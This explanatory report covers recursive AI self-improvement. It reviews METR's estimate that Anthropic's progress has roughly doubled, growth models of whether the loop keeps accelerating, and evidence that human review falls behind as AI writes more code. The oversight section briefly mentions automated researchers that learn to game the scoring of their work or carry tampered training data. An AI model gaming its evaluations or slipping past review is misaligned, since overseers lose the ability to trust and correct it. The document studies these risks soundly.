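# How Faster AI Self-Improvement Increases Risk

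## What recursive self-improvement is and how fast it runs today

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". A partial form of this loop is now routine at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and ChatGPT models. Their engineers use the current model to write code, run experiments and sort through results as they build the next one.

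The loop has also become fast enough to measure. In November 2026, the AI safety nonprofit METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in earlier years (Marketplace, *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*, 2026). It estimated that the use of AI in the research itself could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Current arguments about AI risk rely heavily on these two figures, but there are serious reservations about both.

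### The loop, step by step

To build a new model, developers first train a very large network to predict text. They then refine it with reinforcement learning, in which the network receives a numerical reward for outputs that pass some check, and they test it along the way. At every stage, researchers have to think of possible improvements, turn them into code, try them in small training runs and decide which ones to include in the large run. All of this is AI research and development (AI R&D), and AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of it.

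Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make the team's next model better at mathematics, and describes the idea to the current model. The model suggests several variants, writes the code to build each data mix, starts a small training run for each, fixes a bug that crashes one of them, and returns a chart with a short account of which variant did best. The researcher decides whether to trust the result. If the team uses the best variant in the large training run, the next model is a little better than it would have been, and the team got there sooner. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher saying that in their daily work people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

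The successor then takes over the same job. It makes fewer mistakes, so the researcher can give it longer tasks and check them less often. A generation is one cycle of this loop, from a model to the successor it helped build. If each generation helps more than the one before, the next model arrives sooner. Rodriguez concludes that each cycle then leaves less time to verify a new model before it starts work on its own replacement, which worries safety researchers. Whether the intervals keep shrinking depends on computing power, data and good ideas, any of which could run short.

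### Assistance, a self-reinforcing loop and full automation

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for very different arrangements. The mildest is AI assistance, in which people run the research and hand parts of it to a model. Assistance can be a one-off gain. If a coding tool saves every team a fifth of its time, and that saving never grows, models arrive somewhat earlier and the pace then holds steady.

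A self-reinforcing loop requires each model to be a better research assistant than the last, by enough that the pace of improvement keeps rising. People may still direct everything in such a loop. In the extreme case, full automation, AI systems choose the questions, do the work and train their successor, and no human is needed.

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, reports that some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. The process is already years old under the broad definition, since John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. It has not begun under the strict definition.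 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though they could become capable of it "in the near future", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. Two laboratories with identical practices could therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started. The broad definition is better for thinking about risk, because several of the dangers appear well before AI can improve itself without humans.

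### Three changes that arrive together

As AI takes over more of the research, successor models arrive sooner. Fewer humans take part, since work that once passed through several engineers now passes through one who reads a summary. One model's outputs also become inputs to the next. Its code runs the training, its judgements may grade the successor's answers, and its text may end up in the training data.

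Each of these changes can happen without the others, though in practice they tend to come together and arguments about self-improving AI often treat them as a single thing. A company that doubled its staff and its chips might speed up development with as many people involved as ever. A company that used AI to cut staff but kept its old release schedule would have fewer people in the process and no extra speed. The reuse of outputs that Thickstun describes went on for years while AI did only a small part of the work.

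The distinction matters most for proposed remedies. Amodei's post of 30 November also committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones; he recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times. A waiting period delays the new model's use in research but does not by itself put more people into that research, and once it ends, the model's code goes into its successor as before.

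A risk channel is a causal path by which faster or more automated AI development makes harm more likely. A full description of one includes the change that starts it, what goes wrong as a result, and the harm at the end. For example, if new models arrive sooner, testers get fewer weeks with each one. They miss a dangerous habit that takes longer than that to find, and the company deploys the model with the habit intact. A critic can dispute any step, perhaps by pointing out that the company could hire more testers or give its testers AI tools. It helps to examine channels separately because an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

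### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of what the public knows about the speed of recursive self-improvement comes from the companies doing it. The main exception is the work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit funded by donations. METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, though they give it free use of their models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

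METR had unusually deep access. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and internal documents on autonomous research, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. The team was small, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary of the report.

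METR set out to estimate a speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period, in this case March 2024 to October 2025. This is different from a gain in one worker's productivity. A programmer who writes code ten times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for a training run to finish. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's safety policy makes the same distinction. The policy defines a doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year and states that this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity.

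METR's main measure is a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one ECI score. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which it can also apply to models it has never released. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a passage that puts the later rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure is a ratio of growth rates, so it does not mean that the newest model is twice as capable as the one before.

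Much of the case depends on models the public cannot use. METR's data included three of them, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out the explanation that scores jumped once with Claude Mythos, a particularly large model, and otherwise rose at the old rate. He concedes that the released models alone could be explained that way. The internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards (the safety documents that accompany its models), to about 1.9.

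Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez adds that almost all of them came out near two. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its position, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. A company that starts behind can speed up relative to its own past by catching up, and METR lists an unusually slow early growth rate at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The 1.9 figure therefore describes one company and is weak evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

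The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. He argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that the rest of the line is only about 1.4 times as steep. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That answers part of Ord's point, though one big jump in a short series can steepen a fitted line even when compute grows at a constant rate over the longer run. Rodriguez reports a different reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that wasn't redacted.

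Drawing partly on the redacted material, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range reflects the team's judgement of its own uncertainty, whereas the confidence interval on the index was calculated. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, most of the team, but not all, settled on the doubling. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns to research and the field's dependence on ever more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Evidence that moves people away from what they expected deserves some extra weight,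 even when outsiders cannot see all of it.

"Well-specified" tasks have a clear test of success, such as a coding problem with a right answer. METR does not know whether messier work has sped up as much. The AECI leans towards tasks that are easy to verify, which may make models look more capable than they are, and models are approaching the top scores on its benchmarks. But METR also sees signs that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects.

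METR guesses that most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be running at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI. One reason for attributing so much to AI is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted. Another is that the acceleration began in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The interviews and surveys also support this explanation. None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison, and METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025.

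The public cannot check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed it. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some force, since publishing those details would add to the problem METR was studying. But everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important part of the case.

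Some details of the process affect how much to trust that judgement. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed both facts and its worry that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

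Anthropic has not disputed the general picture. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR checked that claim against the private version of the report in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its own doubling threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Five days earlier, McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks. The most valuable thing that analysis could include would be the intermediate measures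 that METR could not publish.

A doubling alone does not show that the loop reinforces itself, because a large one-off gain from AI assistance would look the same over a single year. A speed-up that keeps increasing would be better evidence. METR reports some evidence that certain growth rates have recently increased again, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it is not confident in its current view.

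### How much of the work AI now does

Besides its pace, the loop can be measured by how the work is divided between people and models. In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, up from under 1% in February. Fortune explains that "leads" means Claude gets a broad instruction and does most of the task itself, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure should be treated with caution, though rating error is unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise. The percentage also doesn't measure how important the tasks are. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". According to extracts in Mowshowitz's newsletter, Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration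 currently comes mainly from models that assist people.

In the same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its measure is not comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI sets a standard for a system, while Anthropic estimates a share of all research work.

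Staff surveys give much higher estimates. In polls and interviews described by The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. Compared with the twofold speed-up in the models themselves, this suggests that people overrate the help, that faster individual work runs into limits elsewhere, or probably both. METR has reason to suspect that people overrate the help. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, criticising its sample size and the framing of its questions and citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

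## What decides whether the loop keeps accelerating

A better AI model makes research faster, but every improvement also uses up some of the ideas that were easiest to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on which effect is stronger, and also on things that better software cannot directly supply, such as chips and time. Researchers usually study the question with a model of technological growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

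### The growth model

Let A be the quality of AI software. One way to measure A is by how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level of ability, so A doubles when new methods halve the computing power needed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

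Two numbers determine how A grows. The return to research effort, λ (lambda), is usually at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, a team twice the size makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The other number, β (beta), measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is 0.5, then once A has doubled, its growth rate with the same team is about 29% lower.

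Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of A also doubles the research effort. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by A^λ, while the harder ideas divide it by A^β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the combined result, which in terms of the growth rate is:

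growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

(∝ means "is proportional to".) With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.1, and the growth rate rises by about 7% each time A doubles. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about 5.6 months, and after ten doublings the software is improving twice as fast as at the start. With β = 0.9, the exponent is −0.3, and the growth rate falls by about 19% per doubling. After ten doublings it is an eighth of what it was, so if the first doubling took six months, the next takes four years.

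The ratio r = λ/β expresses the same thing in a form that is easier to interpret. It is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. In the accelerating case r is 1.2, so a doubling of effort leads to 1.2 doublings of software, which supply 1.2 doublings of effort for the next round. In the fading case r is about 0.67, and each round returns less than went into it. The dividing line is r = 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which has the same dividing line but otherwise different values.)

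Because A measures efficiency, the loop in this model produces more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, r, can be estimated from past growth rates. If software has improved at a steady pace, r is roughly the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency tripled each year. They assume that research effort also tripled, because staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. That makes r about 1, which is the dividing line.

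Other published growth rates would change the estimate of r considerably. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. With the same threefold growth in effort, these give an r of about 0.4 and 2.1. The effort figure is uncertain too, because the companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If spending on AI agents has become a large part of the total, effort is growing faster than threefold and r is lower. The method also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable just when the loop starts to speed up progress.

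Cunningham and colleagues report that earlier studies, by Ege Erdil and others in 2024 and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, found that software progress does not keep accelerating without some additional feedback. Any lasting acceleration would have to come from something like AI's contribution to the research effort, so the size of this contribution is at least as important as r.

### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

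The rule that r must exceed 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, the feedback is weaker, and Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much model ability rises when software improves and by how much research effort rises when models become more able. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

They measure ability in ECI points. Doubling training compute has historically added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software quality adds the same. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

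To see how close the companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early evidence did not clearly show that AI helped programmers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model comparable to Opus 4.8, made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that research depends on computing power as well as staff, so research effort grows less than staff productivity. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though they expect the effect of each point to keep rising.

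The result of this rough calculation depends on r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. However, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points comes to about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

The 9% is also an average over a long period, so the recent figure could be higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported that their productivity doubled again between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model. If they are right, that would pass the 15% threshold as long as the two models are less than four or five points apart. Self-reports are too unreliable to settle this, but they suggest that a conclusion from September could quickly go out of date.

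METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is compatible with this conclusion. Cunningham and his colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if staff and chips stopped growing, whereas Anthropic has been adding both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold by comparing how much each gain in AI ability adds to later research with how much harder the next gain has become. In Burtsev's model, a company that spends more can progress faster without its loop becoming self-amplifying. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also grow too slowly at first for anyone to tell it from ordinary progress.

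### Generation time

If r stays above 1, the growth model predicts that A becomes infinite in a finite time. In the accelerating example, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about seven and a half years. On a graph, A rises towards a vertical line at that date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become literally infinite. Researchers use such curves because they may describe the growth before that date well, even if something stops it early.

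Ord mainly objects that the standard equations treat feedback as continuous. In practice, an improvement helps further research only after developers build it into a system and put that system to work. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If it were fixed at three months, there could be only four trips in a year. Each would add a finite amount, however large, so A could grow extraordinarily fast without becoming infinite in a finite time.

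A vertical limit requires the generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many trips around the loop to fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that double the speed of computers and then think twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If the times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the first, their sum would grow without bound and there would be no vertical limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters, because even a fixed gain per trip is enough if the trips shorten fast enough.

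In practice, each generation probably has a minimum length. Some loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Designing a better training process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out without a better model. Ord thinks a plausible path starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI shortens each generation. On this path, growth settles at a steady but much faster rate once generations can't get any shorter, and it eventually levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

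Burtsev's model has a similar speed limit. If each gain in research ability produces a gain one and a half times as large in the next cycle, the extra ability can grow by at most 50% per cycle, however much research a company does. That limit is 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles and about fivefold with three-month cycles. The length of the development cycle is therefore worth measuring separately, and Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report it.

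Ord does not conclude that self-improvement is safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, people would still face ten years' worth of progress every year.

### What could slow the loop

AI researchers can propose far more experiments than a company has chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If research needs ideas and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. The shortage matters less if better researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, have tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

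Tom Davidson, who considered this question in an earlier study with Eth, thinks METR's assessment narrows the disagreement. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the strongest claims about the computing bottleneck have been disproved, because a company has roughly doubled its pace through extra AI labour without running short of computing. He does not think this disproves the more plausible claim that a shortage will slow progress later. The strength of his argument depends on whether METR is right to attribute most of the speed-up to AI.

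Some improvements may also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others in which methods for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern comes from how AI works, a company with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer and fewer useful improvements, however many AI researchers it ran. But the pattern may only reflect what people have looked for, because companies have been building ever larger models and their researchers had good reason to seek methods that work at that scale.

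Training also takes time, which is one reason to expect a minimum time between AI generations. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening the training of their successors, and expected that training could eventually get no shorter.

The remaining limit on acceleration is work that AI cannot do. If AI did four-fifths of research instantly and people did the last fifth at their old speed, the whole process would go only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to produce "growth spurts", because AI is best at improvements that are easy to check. Suppose the low-level programs that run on a company's chips use half of what the chips can do. AI could quickly optimise these programs, but could at most double their performance. Progress would then slow until AI got better at the harder parts, such as designing new kinds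 of model.

Better models also earn money, which buys more chips and data. This commercial loop is slower than the software loop, but it can ease the shortages that would otherwise stop the software loop. Resistance from outside the industry can make those shortages worse. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

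### Why new data may not settle the dispute

METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months but was not confident in that view. Forecasters have nevertheless drawn strong conclusions from its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from their group, the AI Futures Project. They now expect a system that a company would prefer to all its human researchers, probably in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

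Cotra's argument depends heavily on its "if". Davidson distinguishes evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research from evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the first claim and moderately support the second. A company could automate all its research in 2027 and still find that r was 0.7.

Another year of measurements may not settle whether the loop keeps accelerating. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the question. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the participants with strong views fell roughly into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other a plateau well before that. Each camp could explain away evidence against its view.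 If a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blamed poor software tools and expected the problem to disappear. If AI took over more research tasks, optimists concluded that the loop was speeding up, while sceptics replied that AI was doing the easy tasks first and would reach the hard ones sooner.

Ord notes that, mathematically, whether growth heads for a vertical limit depends on the whole future path of the feedback, and a measurement covers only a short part of that path. Rising growth rates, such as 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, therefore do not prove that there is a vertical limit ahead.

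Measurement is still useful despite these arguments, because the two camps disagree about the long run, while people who manage risk mostly need to know about the next year or two. Repeated estimates of how much each new model adds to research effort, how long each generation takes and where people still do essential work would show whether the feedback is getting stronger. Companies already have most of this information.

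### One doubling, steady acceleration or a fade

Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress once and the pace then stays at that level. Each year would bring two years' worth of new abilities, and people whose own work has not sped up would have half as long to deal with each one. That is a serious problem, but it would not keep growing. A company could hire more testers, give them better tools or wait longer before each release. If twice the effort was enough this year, it would probably be enough next year.

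Under steady acceleration, no fixed response would keep up. If the pace doubled every year, safeguards that matched it in the first year would cover half of what was needed in the second and a quarter in the third. The time between the first signs of a dangerous ability and its full development would also keep shrinking, so governments and companies that wait for a clear warning before acting could run out of time.

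If the loop fades, the pressure eases and people can catch up. But models can still improve a great deal as growth slows, and any harm done in the fast period remains. Copies of a dangerous model may already be in use, and its successors may have inherited its errors.

Some risk channels depend little on whether r is above or below 1. If testers get half as many weeks with a new model, that is a problem this year, whatever happens to the growth rate later. The same is true if AI produces twice as much work for human reviewers to check. Errors can pass from one generation to the next without any speed-up, as long as each model learns from its predecessor's output. A lead over rivals depends more on r. A three-month lead is worth twice as much once the pace of progress doubles, but its value keeps growing only if the acceleration continues. A convincing argument that the loop will fizzle out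 would therefore weaken the case for a runaway lead but do little to reduce the other risks.

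## Human review of AI-run research falls behind

If AI doubles the code and experiments a company produces, people have twice as much to check. They can respond by asking more staff to review, checking less carefully, checking only some of the work, or handing the checking to AI. A software company researchers studied in detail did all four at once, and human review still fell behind.

### The oversight gap

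*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. A manager who approves every change without understanding what it does has very little oversight.

Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight people achieve can fall short of their capacity because a company may decide that checking costs too much, or may neglect it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand but don't specify how much oversight is needed in total, because oversight costs money and can slow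 research, and people disagree about how much cost and delay is worthwhile.

Automation can widen the gap by raising the demand for review. Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people do. They may also make more mistakes, because their abilities are limited, someone has tampered with their training data, or they have learned to game the scoring of their work. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, since approving the next training run could bring a much larger jump in ability than it does today.

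Automating AI research can weaken human review. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work, and a handful of them may end up making the decisions about dangerous AI abilities. The remaining researchers do less of the work themselves and can lose the detailed knowledge that helps them spot errors. AI results may be harder to follow, particularly if they use unfamiliar mathematics, and people check less carefully when they are rushed.

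But AI agents leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a colleague's. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical with human staff and would meet their objections. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, and AI tools can help them do so. Better systems may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. Chan and colleagues compare this shift to the move from writing processor instructions to using modern programming languages, which let developers build far more complex software that still does roughly what they intend.

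Automation increases research output almost by default, but most of its benefits for review arrive only if the company devotes resources to them. Logs help only if somebody reads them, and researchers can use the time they save to check the agents' work or to start more experiments, which also need review.

### The review queue

Suppose a team of reviewers can check 120 code changes a day. Two in every 100 changes contain a fault, and reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the changes they check. At 100 changes a day, the team can check them all. On average, it catches 1.4 of the 2 faults and misses 0.6.

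AI then doubles output to 200 changes a day, with the same share of faults and the same reviewers. The reviewers check 120 changes, which contain 2.4 faults, and miss 0.72 of those faults. The other 80 changes go in unchecked, with another 1.6 faults. About 2.3 faults now escape each day, nearly four times as many as before, although output has only doubled.

The jump occurs because reviewers have limited time. They can check up to 120 changes a day, and each of these adds 0.006 escaped faults. Each change beyond 120 adds 0.02, more than three times as many. At 400 changes a day, 6.3 faults would escape daily.

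These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare remedies:

| What happens at 200 changes a day | Faults that escape each day |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check 120 changes and the rest go in unchecked | 2.3 |
| Reviewers pick the riskiest 120, which contain 90% of the faults | 1.5 |
| The company adds enough reviewers to check all 200 | 1.2 |
| Better AI halves the share of faulty changes, and reviewers still check 120 | 1.2 |
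| Better AI halves the share of faulty changes, and reviewers check all 200 | 0.6 |

Escaped faults return to their starting level only in the last row. The company could also hold every change until someone has checked it. That would keep escaped faults at about 0.7 a day, but the backlog would grow by 80 changes a day, and after 20 working days the reviewers would be more than 13 days behind. A company racing its competitors is unlikely to accept that delay for long.

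The example also treats all faults as equally harmful. If more powerful models made each fault twice as damaging, the expected harm would be nearly eight times the original. Some faults in training code could persist in later models.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect and discuss before someone merges it into the shared version. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

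The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer with others in the same calendar months, they found a gain of about 1.5 times at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. They are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

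The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, because the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

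The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed must have risen much faster than the percentage did, because total volume also tripled. If 11% of the old volume and 32% of the new volume went without human review, the number rose roughly ninefold.

Careful review also slowed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes were merged without written human comments.

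### What flat revert rates show

If this thinner review had let many more faults through, developers should have made more reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. In the queue example, the share of changes with an escaped fault nearly doubles, from 0.6% to 1.2%. At the company, however, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only a little, from 91% to 85%.

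He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If AI-written changes had been breaking the product every week, someone would have undone them. AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people no longer looked for, or the AI may have made fewer faults to begin with. In the queue example, changes that people don't check get no review at all, but at this company most such changes probably got an AI review.

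The merge rate, which measures how often changes get through review, is much less informative because it would also stay high if reviewers became more lenient. Reverts are more informative because they happen afterwards, but they only catch faults that somebody has noticed and chosen to undo. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that heavy AI use raised each developer's reverts by about 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

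Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, faster than pull requests overall. Without the company's bug-tracking records, He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They did find that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change. But developers were about as likely to open a new feature then, which suggests they were simply busier. Neither test would detect code that works today but becomes hard to maintain in two years.

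Applying the result to an AI laboratory is also risky. This company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses, and many faults in such a product produce complaints. At a laboratory, nobody outside the team would notice if a fault in training code made a model slightly worse, or if a fault in a safety test made the model look better than it is.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged and 60% of closed AI-assisted pull requests received no outside review or comment. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by humans.

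Some of the disagreement may come from how comments are counted, because larger changes can attract more comments in total but fewer per line of code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others.

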